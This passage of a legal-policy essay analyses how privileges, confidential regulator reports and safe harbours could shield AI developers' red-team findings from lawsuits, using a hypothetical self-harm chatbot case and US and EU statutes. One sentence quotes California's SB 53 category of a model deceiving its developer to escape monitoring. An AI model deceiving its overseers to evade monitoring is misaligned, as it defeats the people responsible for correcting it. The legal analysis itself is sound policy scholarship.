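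Developers can get part of the same protection now by putting lawyers in charge of the testing. Eichen and colleagues recommend two separate tracks, one for ordinary business testing and another, with different staff, for legal advice. Their model is the retailer Target, which ran two investigations of a data breach and kept the lawyer-directed one out of discovery. When they wrote, no court had ruled on lawyer-client privilege for AI red-teaming. A more recent decision, *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025), is encouraging for companies because the Ninth Circuit relied on that privilege to reverse an order unsealing a sheriff's department's reviews of critical incidents.

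This route is bad for safety because sharing the report too widely can forfeit the privilege, so a chatbot company might keep the 14 failures from the engineers best able to fix them. This is probably the best argument for a separate statute, which could protect the report without requiring the company to hide it from its own staff.

### The lending privilege

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and certain other characteristics. In 1996 Congress added a privilege (now 15 U.S.C. 1691c-1) for lenders that test themselves for violations. Regulation B, a federal rule, supplies most of the details. In a typical self-test, pairs of testers pose as borrowers with similar finances but different races, and the lender compares how its staff treat them.

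Only a voluntary test qualifies, and the lender must design it and use it to check its compliance with the Act. The test must also create information that the lender could not get from its loan files. The lender can then withhold the results, data, analysis and drafts, both from applicants who sue under the Act and from the agencies that enforce it. It can't withhold the loan files or a statistical study of them. It also can't withhold the fact that it ran a test, or the test's dates, scope and method.

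If the results show that a violation probably occurred, the lender must correct it to keep the privilege. The correction has to be reasonably likely to remedy the violation's cause and effects, so the lender must identify the policy or practice at fault and work out how far the problem extends. It may have to compensate applicants whom the test identified as probable victims, but not the people who posed as borrowers. Correcting the violation is not an admission that the lender broke the law.

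The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any part of the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, if it relies on the results in its own defence, or if it can't produce the records a court needs to decide whether the privilege applies. After a court has found a violation or the lender has admitted one, the plaintiff or the agency can obtain the results, but only for use in setting the penalty or remedy.

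A lender that uses an AI model to score applicants could probably claim this privilege today for some tests. For example, it could give the model pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and the scores would be new information. If it instead studied the model's past decisions on real applicants, its findings would come from the loan files and plaintiffs could obtain them, even though that study might well be more informative about actual discrimination.

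Suppose Congress copied the rule for chatbots. The 200 simulated conversations would count as a self-test, but a study of real users' conversations would not. The company would have to disclose that it had tested long conversations about self-harm shortly before the release, which would already give the user's lawyers a strong hint. To keep the rest privileged, it would have to show that the filter was an appropriate correction. The best evidence against the filter is the tester's email, but the email also analyses the test results, so the privilege would cover it unless the filter was inadequate. A judge would probably have to read the email in private to decide whether the privilege applied.

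The exception for penalties could be the most important part of the rule for the user. He would have to prove liability without the report, but if he succeeded, he could use it to argue for punitive damages. A use limit does almost the reverse, because he could use the report to prove the flaw but not to argue for punitive damages. The lending rule therefore protects a careful company from losing because it tested, but gives less protection to one that tested, did too little about the results and lost anyway.

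### The road-safety statute

Congress has given surveys of dangerous roads a much blunter protection. To receive federal money for improving roads, a state or local government has to survey all its public roads, identify the hazardous places and set priorities for fixing them. States complained in the 1970s that a thorough survey would increase their liability for accidents at places they had listed but not yet repaired. The federal Department of Transportation came to think that states were holding back on the surveys, and in 1987 Congress barred them from evidence.

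The original bar only made the surveys inadmissible, and some state courts let plaintiffs obtain them in discovery as long as the jury never saw them. Congress extended the bar to discovery in 1991, and in 1995 widened it to cover data that an agency had collected for the programme as well as data it had compiled. *Discovery and admission as evidence of certain reports and surveys* (2023), the current text in the U.S. Code, covers reports, surveys, schedules, lists and data in any action for damages over an accident at a place they mention. Unlike the lending privilege, this protection does not depend on correcting the problem, so a county keeps it even if it lists a deadly junction and then does nothing about it for years.

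In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court decided how much the statute protects. Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a crash at a junction in Washington State in July 1996. The county's first request for federal money to improve the junction had failed, and its second succeeded three weeks after her death. Her family wanted the junction's accident history, including reports by the police and the sheriff. The county refused, arguing that the statute protected even the sheriff's original report once the public works department had copied it for a funding application. The family argued that it protected only what the department had created.

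The Court took a position between the two. The public works department could withhold the copies it had collected for the programme, but a sheriff who had written or gathered the reports for law enforcement had to produce them. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that courts should read privileges narrowly, and he saw no sign in the text that Congress wanted to leave plaintiffs worse off than if the funding programme had never existed.

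The Court also upheld the statute as a valid regulation of interstate commerce. It held that Congress could reasonably believe the bar would lead to more diligent surveys, franker discussion and safer roads, but it did not find that the bar had done so. A federal shield for AI testing would probably pass the same test, since developers sell their systems nationally. But the justices declined to decide a separate objection that Congress may not dictate rules of evidence to state courts hearing state claims, which would matter for suits like the user's.

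In the chatbot case, a copy of this statute would fully protect the red team's report, however poor the filter was. If the customer support team had received complaints about similar conversations, the user could still get them from that team, even if the red team had copied them into its own file. The analogy is imperfect because *Guillen* distinguished between separate agencies, while a company's support team and red team belong to the same defendant. A court would therefore have to decide based on why each team collected the documents.

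The idea that plaintiffs should end up no worse off is also awkward to apply to AI developers. Congress had created the duty to survey and could fairly say that much of the evidence would not exist without that duty. But AI developers already test their models for their own reasons. If a new statute covers tests they would have run anyway, the people they injure end up worse off.

The two statutes also conflict on whether to protect tests that the law requires. The lending privilege excludes them, while the road-safety statute exists to protect surveys that governments must carry out to get funding. Companies seem not to need an incentive to run tests that are already compulsory. But as the Ninth Circuit acknowledged in *Dowling*, it may be unfair for the state to make a company write a damning assessment of itself and then hand it to its opponent. If legislators protected only voluntary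 AI testing, each new law that required tests would also narrow the protection.

### Proposals for AI tests and audits

Very little scholarship proposes an evidentiary privilege for AI red-teaming or algorithmic audits. Writers often raise the general idea of a safe harbour, but few specify which documents it would cover, in which proceedings it would apply, or how a developer would lose it.

Much of the related work concerns people other than developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for auditors and independent researchers, much like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed. This safe harbour would not stop an injured user from demanding the developer's own test results.

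Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, opposes a privilege for people's conversations with AI systems, and some of his reasons also apply to a privilege for developers' safety tests. He observes that when the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy, it could point to near-uniform state law and a clinical consensus that treatment depends on confidentiality. Nobody has assembled a comparable record for red-teaming. He also worries that parties would shield sensitive material by passing it through whatever channel the law protects. He prefers narrower tools, such as redaction, private review by a judge and protective orders, which restrict who may see a document and what they may do with it. A protective order would keep the red team's report away from competitors and the press, and might prevent outsiders from using it to defeat the filter, but it would not ease the company's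 fear that the report will lose it the case.

By contrast, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts examine a system's observable safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care when dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Under that approach, a developer with good safeguards would want the court to see them, and might struggle to justify withholding the tests behind them.

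### Which documents a shield would cover

Such a statute has to define safety research. A red team's formal report is easy to classify. For harder cases, *Guillen* suggests a useful first question, which is whether the document would exist even if the developer had no testing programme.

Companies would keep a record of the decision to release even without a legal incentive, because they have to decide what to ship. That record is also the evidence plaintiffs most need, since, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Dowling*, a company's response to a hazard can show whether it took the danger seriously. But the decision is hard to separate from the test results, because a good decision memo discusses them. A court could redact the results and leave the decision, so the jury would learn that the head of product had rejected a delay but not what the red team had found. That would be strange evidence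 to give a jury, and the company might prefer to disclose everything. If the shield covered the whole memo, though, executives could protect any release decision by attaching a test report to it.

Whether an automated log is protected depends on where it comes from. A log of the injured user's own conversation is a business record, and neither statute would protect it. The transcripts of the red team's 200 simulated conversations exist only because of the test, so the lending rule would cover them as data that the test created. Monitoring has features of both, because software that scores every live conversation for signs of self-harm produces a kind of safety analysis, but does so as part of the company's ordinary operations. The lending rule would leave those scores unprotected, because a lender can't withhold information derived from its customer files by summarising it. That seems the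 better rule for AI too, since otherwise a developer could shield its knowledge of what is happening to its users by automating the analysis.

Logs of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, raise a more practical problem. ComplexDiscovery describes companies deciding which of these logs to preserve and produce when the logs are subject to two sets of retention schedules and rarely appear on the charts that show who holds what. A shield that depends on a record's purpose will not work well if the company can't tell whether a log came from a test or from a customer.

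Staff chat messages are harder, because testers may use one channel to share results, complain about a deadline and speculate about what the lawyers will say. Regulation B protects working papers and drafts, but if a lender designs a test for several purposes, the regulation protects only the part that checks compliance with the Act. A similar rule for AI would require lawyers to sort messages one by one, at the kind of cost that the state agency in *Cahoo* complained about. Protecting the whole channel would be cheaper, but it would encourage managers to hold awkward discussions there. A statute could instead protect only documents that the developer marks as test records when it creates them. Testers would know in advance what they could safely write, but they would have to be careful everywhere else, and people often first write down a doubt in an informal message.

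An employee's warning may be the most valuable document in the case, and the argument for shielding it is weaker than it looks, because the company carries the liability while the employee usually wants someone to act. In the chatbot case, the tester's email has force partly because a manager who ignores it creates evidence against the company. If the email were privileged, the company would control the privilege, and the manager could ignore the tester more safely. A shield might still make managers more willing to invite written warnings. One compromise would be to protect warnings made as part of a formal test, at least until the developer has had time to respond, and leave other warnings unprotected. The tester's email could count as either kind, because it criticises the company's fix after the red team had reported.

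The lending statute's privilege ends if anyone with lawful access to the test results voluntarily discloses them to an agency, an applicant or the public. Read literally, this means one employee entitled to see the results could end the lender's protection by sending them to a regulator. A legislature that copied the statute for AI would have to decide whether to keep this rule, which seriously weakens a company's protection but leaves important leverage to an employee whose warning was not acted on.

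Results that a developer has already published need no protection from discovery, but publishing some results raises the question of whether the rest stay protected. Under the lending rule, publishing any part of the results forfeits the privilege. AI developers routinely publish summaries of their tests when they release a model, as OpenAI did with the scores that the Raine family cites, so a rule that strict would either protect very little or encourage developers to publish less. The road-safety statute does not address publication. A middle course would be to follow what courts do with lawyer-client privilege. Eichen and colleagues explain that judges ask whether fairness requires the undisclosed material to be disclosed too, and are more likely to order it if a company has revealed only the favourable parts.

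That approach would matter most in suits for deception, like the one the eight attorneys general brought against OpenAI. To prove deception, they would want to compare the company's public claims with its internal results from the same period. An absolute privilege that applied in government suits would let a company publish its good scores and withhold the bad ones from officials investigating whether it had misled the public.

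## Reports to regulators that cannot be used against the developer

A developer may send a regulator a risk assessment or an account of an accident, either because the law requires it or because the developer wants help. A plaintiff suing the developer would want to see the report as well as the research behind it. The report can do more damage than the research because it states in a few plain sentences what went wrong and when the developer knew. Supporters of protecting such reports argue that regulators will learn more if developers have less to fear. A law can protect a report in at least four ways, but most of them would do little to hinder a plaintiff.

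### How a report could reach a jury

Suppose the company in the chatbot case had to send a state agency a summary of its red team's findings before release. Officials read the summary, store it and perhaps forward it to another agency. The company keeps the red team's original report and a copy of the summary.

Anyone can request a public agency's records without filing a lawsuit, so a journalist, a competitor or a lawyer looking for clients could get the summary. An exemption from public-records law prevents this, and it is usually what legislators mean when they call a report confidential. The exemption does little against a plaintiff, who can demand the company's own copy in discovery. If the plaintiff asks the agency instead, officials in California can claim a privilege for information they received in confidence. A judge can override that privilege, and it doesn't cover the company's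 copy.

Another protection is a rule that reporting is not an admission. US medical device regulations contain one, so a manufacturer that reports an injury may still deny that its device caused it. Under a similar rule for AI, the user's lawyer could not tell jurors that the chatbot company had conceded fault by filing the summary. The lawyer might still be able to read them the sentence about 14 failures in 200 conversations, since it is the company's own statement of fact.

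When lawyers direct red-teaming in order to give legal advice, the results can be privileged, but most federal appeals courts would hold that a company waives that privilege against everyone by showing the results to a regulator. Congress has removed this risk for banks, which can give privileged documents to their supervisors and still withhold them from plaintiffs. A similar rule for AI developers would not protect ordinary red-team reports, which are not privileged.

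Only a bar on use in lawsuits reliably keeps the summary from the jury. Congress wrote a strong one into the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a law on reporting cyberattacks against services such as power and hospitals. Under that law, plaintiffs cannot obtain a company's report in discovery or put it in evidence. The bar also covers drafts and messages the company created solely to prepare the report. All other records stay open to discovery. In the chatbot case, a bar like this would cover the summary, but the user could still get what he first wanted, the red team's original report and the tester's email.

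A narrow bar of this kind removes the extra legal risk of reporting, but not the legal risk of having run the tests. A legislature could also protect the research behind the report. It would then need a limit like the one in *Guillen*, or a company could shield almost any embarrassing document by attaching it to a filing.

### Proposals for safe harbours

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes which recipients should get which information. Details of how a developer trains its models would go only to government. Test results, including those from red-teaming, and accounts of accidents and near misses would go to government, other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive other developers' information only if it shared its own. Competitors that took part would therefore learn of the chatbot company's 14 failures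 and could look for the same fault in their own products. But each additional recipient would make it harder for the company to claim that the results were privileged.

Kolt and colleagues expect developers to hesitate to report because of concerns about trade secrets, reputation, legal liability and the chance that competitors won't take part. They also worry that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. In Polinsky and Shavell's model of product risks, firms do test less when they have to publish bad results. The worry applies mainly to test results, because an injured user may reveal an accident even if the developer doesn't.

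One proposal for a mandatory reporting system is a safe harbour against liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", modelled on existing ones in environmental and financial regulation. This could mean either of two rules. On a narrow reading, nobody could sue the company for making the report, for example because it contained a business partner's secrets. That rule would not affect an injured user's lawsuit over the chatbot itself. On a broad reading, nobody could use the report as evidence in any lawsuit. Even the broad rule would do little to reduce developers' fear of testing unless it also covered the tests.

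For a voluntary system, Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from some of the reports that competitors and experts see, while letting trusted officials see the names. This would protect a company's reputation, but it would not keep the company's files from a plaintiff who has sued it, since the plaintiff already knows which company to ask for them. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, and two of his co-authors were also there, so the paper's account of what developers fear probably reflects some inside knowledge and perhaps some self-interest.

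*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts convened at the request of California's governor, cites evidence that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. It concludes that reporting systems may work better when everyone involved wants to reduce the risk, or when the system offers safe harbours or other incentives. One of its examples is aviation, where limited immunity from enforcement encourages people to report safety problems. That immunity protects against the regulator's penalties, not against lawsuits by injured passengers.

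Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could be exempt from some mandatory reporting if it tested its product sufficiently before release and published a summary. This would reward testing directly. The weakness is that accident reports are most valuable when testing missed something.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop at which 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes. Participants asked what would protect a developer, an evaluator or a government body that disclosed a way for harm to happen before anyone had a remedy. The report recommends safe harbours for reporting in good faith. Early warnings are the most useful but also carry the greatest legal risk, because a company that reports a danger, has no fix and releases the product anyway has documented its own recklessness.

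Some participants wanted a neutral body, outside both government and industry, to receive the reports. They pointed to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which they said was a response to companies' reluctance to share data with regulators. A neutral recipient would ease a developer's fear of the regulator, but a court can also order a private body to produce documents. The reports would be protected from such an order only if the recipient removed the names and kept no originals, and the developer would still have its own copy.

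All three works discuss developers' safe harbours in only a few sentences, and none includes a draft rule. They support the general idea more than any particular version of it. Some developers voluntarily disclosed incidents in 2026 without this protection, so fear of lawsuits evidently doesn't stop all of them from disclosing.

### What California, New York and the European Union protect

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These incidents include injuries that result from losing control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with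 its weights, the numbers that training produces. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", and cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk.

The chatbot company would probably have nothing to report. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One user's injury is far below that threshold, and nobody lost control of the chatbot in the usual sense.

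SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's model will contribute to mass harm, so a developer that reports harm from such a risk comes close to telling the state in writing that the harm was foreseeable. It must also give its reasons for classifying the incident this way, perhaps before it has finished investigating. It can amend the report later, but a plaintiff could still show jurors the first version. This is a good argument for a rule that reporting is not an admission, which SB 53 lacks.

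Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This requirement could deter testing, because a developer that makes fewer assessments has less to report. SB 53 limits this to some extent by requiring these developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess such risks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. But they write the framework themselves, so a cautious lawyer could advise them to promise fewer assessments.

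The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who need to know. The office or the attorney general may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Both kinds of document are exempt from public-records requests, as are employee warnings protected by the Act. SB 53 gives none of the other three protections. It also preserves all "rights or remedies under existing law", so a developer would struggle to persuade a court that the Act implicitly bars the use of these documents in lawsuits.

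The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's wording closely. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The report will therefore be good evidence of when the developer knew, and because the deadline is shorter than California's, early mistakes are more likely.

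New York's RAISE Act also exempts reports from public-records requests. The exemption refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries of them is in section 1422. A court would probably still read the exemption as covering the summaries, since the Act requires the office to receive them confidentially. The Act otherwise leaves existing remedies alone. Injured people cannot sue over a violation of the Act itself, but they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and ask for the report in discovery.

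The European Union requires more reporting and gives slightly more in return. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, so the injury in the chatbot case could qualify. A voluntary code of practice, which helps providers meet their duties, sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. It also calls for an analysis of the causes, including any safeguards that failed. Companies that sign the code also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and test results around the time of release.

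The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The code's preamble adds that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a statement that neither American law includes. But the preamble of a voluntary code doesn't bind a national court, and neither the Act nor the code preserves a privilege or bars the use of reports in lawsuits. Plaintiffs in Europe have traditionally had much less access to a company's files than plaintiffs in America, so European developers have had less need of such protections. That may change with the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence.

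| Law | Exempt from public-records requests | Not an admission | No waiver of privilege | Barred from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Officials must protect confidential information | In the code's preamble only | No | No |
| US cybersecurity sharing law, 2015 | Yes | No | Yes | No, except suits over the sharing itself |
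| US cyber incident reporting law, 2022 | Yes | Not needed, because of the bar | Yes | Yes, but only the report and its drafts |

### The 2015 cybersecurity law as a model

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to voluntarily share information about cyberattacks with the federal government and one another. It covers technical information such as malicious code or a weakness that attackers could exploit. Some findings by AI red teams might already qualify, such as a way to trick a model into revealing private data, but a finding about self-harm would not.

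A company that follows the Act's rules keeps any privilege it had in the information it shares, and nobody can sue it for sharing that information. The government must withhold the information from public-records requests. But customers whose data is stolen in an attack can still sue the company over the theft, and the Act has no general rule that bars the company's warnings as evidence in their case. A similar law for AI would have almost no effect on the injured chatbot user's claim.

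The Act does more to protect companies from regulators. Government agencies generally can't use what a company shares under it to bring an enforcement action over that company's lawful activities, although they can use the information when writing rules about cyber threats. This protection makes sense for the victim of an attack, but it suits an AI developer less well, because the danger comes from the developer's own product and the regulator may need to act against the developer.

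The law is also close to expiring. It lapsed for about six weeks during the government shutdown in late 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The current extension lasts until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). In early November, business groups were pressing Congress to include a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

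If the law expires, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected, but information they share afterwards would not be. An AI developer deciding whether to report a danger would face the same uncertainty under any temporary protection. A legislature that wants developers to rely on the protection would do better to make it permanent, or at least guarantee it for many years.

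### When only the regulator knows

If the state agency read the chatbot company's summary, kept it confidential and did nothing, users would not know to avoid long conversations with the chatbot, and parents would not know to watch for them. After the injury, the company might tell jurors that the agency had seen the results and raised no objection, while the user could not show them what the report contained. A statute could prevent this by ending the report's protection once the company relies on it in its defence, as the lending privilege does.

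Defenders of confidential reporting reply that a regulator can use what it learns to protect every user before anyone gets hurt, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after an injury. A developer may also tell a regulator about a weakness that criminals would exploit if it were published.

The strength of this reply depends on the regulator's powers. California's Office of Emergency Services can review reports and forward them, but SB 53 doesn't authorise it to order a developer to fix or withdraw a model. The attorney general can seek penalties if a developer fails to report or breaks its own framework, but a developer that promptly reports a danger and doesn't fix it may still have complied with the Act. New York's office can also make rules, and must consider passing reports to the state's attorney general. The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers, since it can require a provider to reduce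 a serious risk and can restrict or recall a model.

Regulators also need people who understand the reports. Kolt and colleagues say the necessary mix of technical skill, security, legal authority and independence would be a new capability for governments. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits would probably be far greater. They also observe that journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a technology's harms, and conclude that policy should often favour public disclosure.

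The state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. California's office will also publish a report on incidents every year from 2027, and New York's will do so from 2028. But the incident information in those reports will be anonymous and combined, so a reader could learn that models had injured people without learning which models.

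For now, the objection has limited force against the American laws. They keep reports from the general public but not from an injured person who sues, and they leave the developer's original research open to discovery. The objection would be much stronger against a law that broadly barred the use of reports in lawsuits and also adopted the 2015 Act's limits on enforcement. Neither the victim nor the regulator could then use the report against the developer, so the argument that the regulator can act would largely fail.

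A legislature could instead limit how long a report stays secret, for example to the 90 days or so that outside researchers usually give a developer before they publish a flaw. If the developer had not dealt with the danger by the deadline, the regulator could name the product in a warning to users. The developer would still have a reason to report early, since it would gain time to fix the problem, but it could not use the report to keep a known danger secret indefinitely.

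## Defences and immunity earned by testing or publishing

An evidence shield or a confidential report to a regulator leaves a developer liable if the other side can prove its case another way. A legislature can instead remove some of the liability, but only for developers that test their systems or publish what they know about them. Texas adopted a limited version in 2025, and bills in Congress and Illinois would go much further.

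### The Texas defence for finding your own violation

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits a short list of practices, most of them only when someone intends the harm. For example, nobody may develop or deploy a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage people to harm themselves. The state attorney general enforces the Act. A court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it does not, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

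The defence is in section 552.105(e) of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it "discovers a violation of this chapter" in one of four ways: by learning of it from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred; through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing"; by following a state agency's guidelines; or through an internal review process. Only the internal review route requires the defendant to substantially comply with a risk framework, which can be the generative AI guidance of NIST, the US standards agency, or another recognised framework.

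A developer that finds a violation by red-teaming therefore does not have to follow any framework. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, a law-firm summary, and Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* instead list compliance with a framework as a separate safe harbour, so a company could escape liability by following one even if it had discovered nothing. But the clause about frameworks starts with "if" and ends with "an internal review process", so it makes sense only as a condition on finding a violation through internal review. If compliance were enough by itself, the last four words would have no purpose.

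A company that follows no framework would therefore want a court to treat its work as testing. It could easily make that case if it had run 200 simulated conversations, but it would find this harder if an engineer had noticed the problem while reading customer complaints. An employee's warning might count as feedback from an "other person", although the company would have to argue that the legislature meant to include its own staff.

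The defence doesn't require the developer to correct the violation, stop it or tell anyone. Under another part of the Act, the attorney general must send the company a notice and wait 60 days before suing, and can't sue at all if the company cures the violation in that time, documents the cure and changes its policies. Read literally, though, the Act would allow a company that had found the violation by red-teaming to ignore the notice and still win. A court could avoid that result by treating whatever the company did after the discovery as a new violation, which the company committed knowingly and so did not "discover".

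These protections probably won't matter often. A company breaks the rule against encouraging self-harm only if it intends its chatbot to do so, and it doesn't need a red team to discover its own intent. In the invented chatbot case, the red team found an unintended flaw, so the company hasn't broken the rule. The attorney general also can't seek penalties over an undeployed system, so a developer that finds and fixes a flaw before release has little need of the defence. The defence is probably most useful for the few rules that don't depend on intent, such as the one that makes a breach of the state's biometric privacy statute a violation of the Act.

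The defence applies only in the attorney general's action, so it changes nothing for the injured user. He can't sue under the Act, but he can still sue for negligence, and the Act has no rule that would stop him from obtaining the red team's report in discovery or using it as evidence.

Claiming the defence could also help a user who sues the developer. To show how it discovered the violation, the developer would have to give the attorney general its test results, and it would probably lose any lawyer-client privilege in them. It would also have to admit the violation in court, and the user's lawyers could quote that admission to the jury. A developer that expects lawsuits from both the attorney general and a user might therefore prefer to pay a $12,000 penalty. One benefit of the defence is that it gives developers a reason to keep dated records of their tests, which they would rather not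 have if they feared only a user's lawsuit.

### Colorado's stricter defence, and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained an earlier, stricter version of this defence. The Act required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. According to a summary by IRMI, an insurance-industry publisher, a developer had an affirmative defence if it discovered a violation through red-teaming, an internal review or feedback it had encouraged, and then cured the violation. In every case, the developer also had to comply with a recognised risk framework and prove that it had met all these conditions. As in Texas, the defence applied only in actions brought by the attorney general.

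The difference in drafting supports the narrow reading of the Texas statute. Colorado's legislators made the framework a separate condition, joined to the rest by "and", so it applied to everyone, whereas the Texas legislators put it inside the clause on internal reviews.

Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. The new law drops the affirmative defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) plays down the loss because the new law also replaces the vague duty of care with clearer rules on notices and human review.

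The remaining protection is a chance to correct violations after the state finds them. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the attorney general must send a company a notice if a cure seems possible, and can sue if the company doesn't cure the violation within 60 days. The attorney general can sue companies that violate the law repeatedly or knowingly without giving them time to cure. The cure rule expires in 2030.

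The exception for knowing violations could penalise testing. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its testers report that it has left a known weakness out of the information it must give employers. If the attorney general finds out before the company corrects this, the testers' report is evidence of a knowing violation, and the company may lose its 60 days to correct the problem. A competitor that never tested its software would keep the 60 days. Under the 2024 law, which gave developers a weak incentive to test, the first company could have corrected the problem and had a defence. The new law also requires developers to tell their business customers about "known limitations", so a developer that looks harder has more to disclose. If anything, the new law weakly discourages testing.

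| | Texas | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a violation by red-teaming gives a defence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer must correct the violation | Not to use this defence | Yes | Yes, within 60 days of a notice, to avoid a suit |
| Developer must follow a risk framework | Only if it relies on an internal review | Yes | No |
| Protects against the attorney general | Yes | Yes | Only through the chance to cure |
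| Protects against injury suits | No | No | No |

The new Colorado law explicitly preserves existing remedies in private lawsuits, including those under product liability law. It also states that complying with it is not a defence to a claim under any other law.

### When the test itself could be a crime

A developer may also face prosecution for running a test. To find out whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material, a red team has to try to make it produce some. Making or possessing such images is a serious crime in many countries, often even when a computer generated them. US federal law gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. The defence doesn't cover producing the images, and it doesn't help a red team that needs hundreds of attempts.

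Developers can test indirectly, for instance by checking whether a model will make both pornography featuring adults and realistic pictures of children. But they then have to guess what the model would do if asked to combine the two.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse imagery. The power would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The government said it would bring in experts to design safeguards to prevent leaks of images and support the testers.

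The Texas Act shows why a general defence for red-teaming is not enough to protect people who test whether a system can produce child pornography. The Act bans developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing such material, and a red team has no such intent. But the Act's red-teaming defence applies only in the attorney general's civil action, so it would not stop a prosecutor from charging the testers under criminal law.

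An exemption for authorised testers is easier to justify than most safe harbours because it protects the testing and not the results. If a developer found that its model could produce abuse images and released it anyway, a victim could still demand the test records and use them in court. People who want the images may pose as testers, which is a good reason to make testers get permission first instead of letting them plead good faith afterwards.

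### Immunity in return for publishing

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, the Senate bill on errors in professional use. To stay immune, a developer would have to keep its published model card and model specification up to date. If the developer found a significant new way for the system to fail, it would have 30 days to update them or lose its immunity. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

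Suppose a system summarises patients' records for doctors. On 1 March, the developer's testers find that it sometimes leaves out allergies, but the developer doesn't update its documents until 20 April. If a doctor relies on a faulty summary on 10 April and the patient has an allergic reaction, the patient can sue the developer because the 30 days are over. If the same thing happens on 20 March, the patient can probably recover only from the doctor, who may not have known about the flaw.

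The patient has to prove when the developer discovered the failure, and the best evidence is the testers' report. The bill therefore makes internal research more important in court, even though the immunity is meant to keep developers out of court. It gives developers a good reason to publish the failures they know about but little reason to look for others, because the 30 days never start if a developer doesn't run the test. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

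Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability when a model causes death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply even if the model had helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers would have to publish a safety plan, and would lose the protection if they caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the bill had no measure for enforcing the plan and that experts thought it unlikely to pass.

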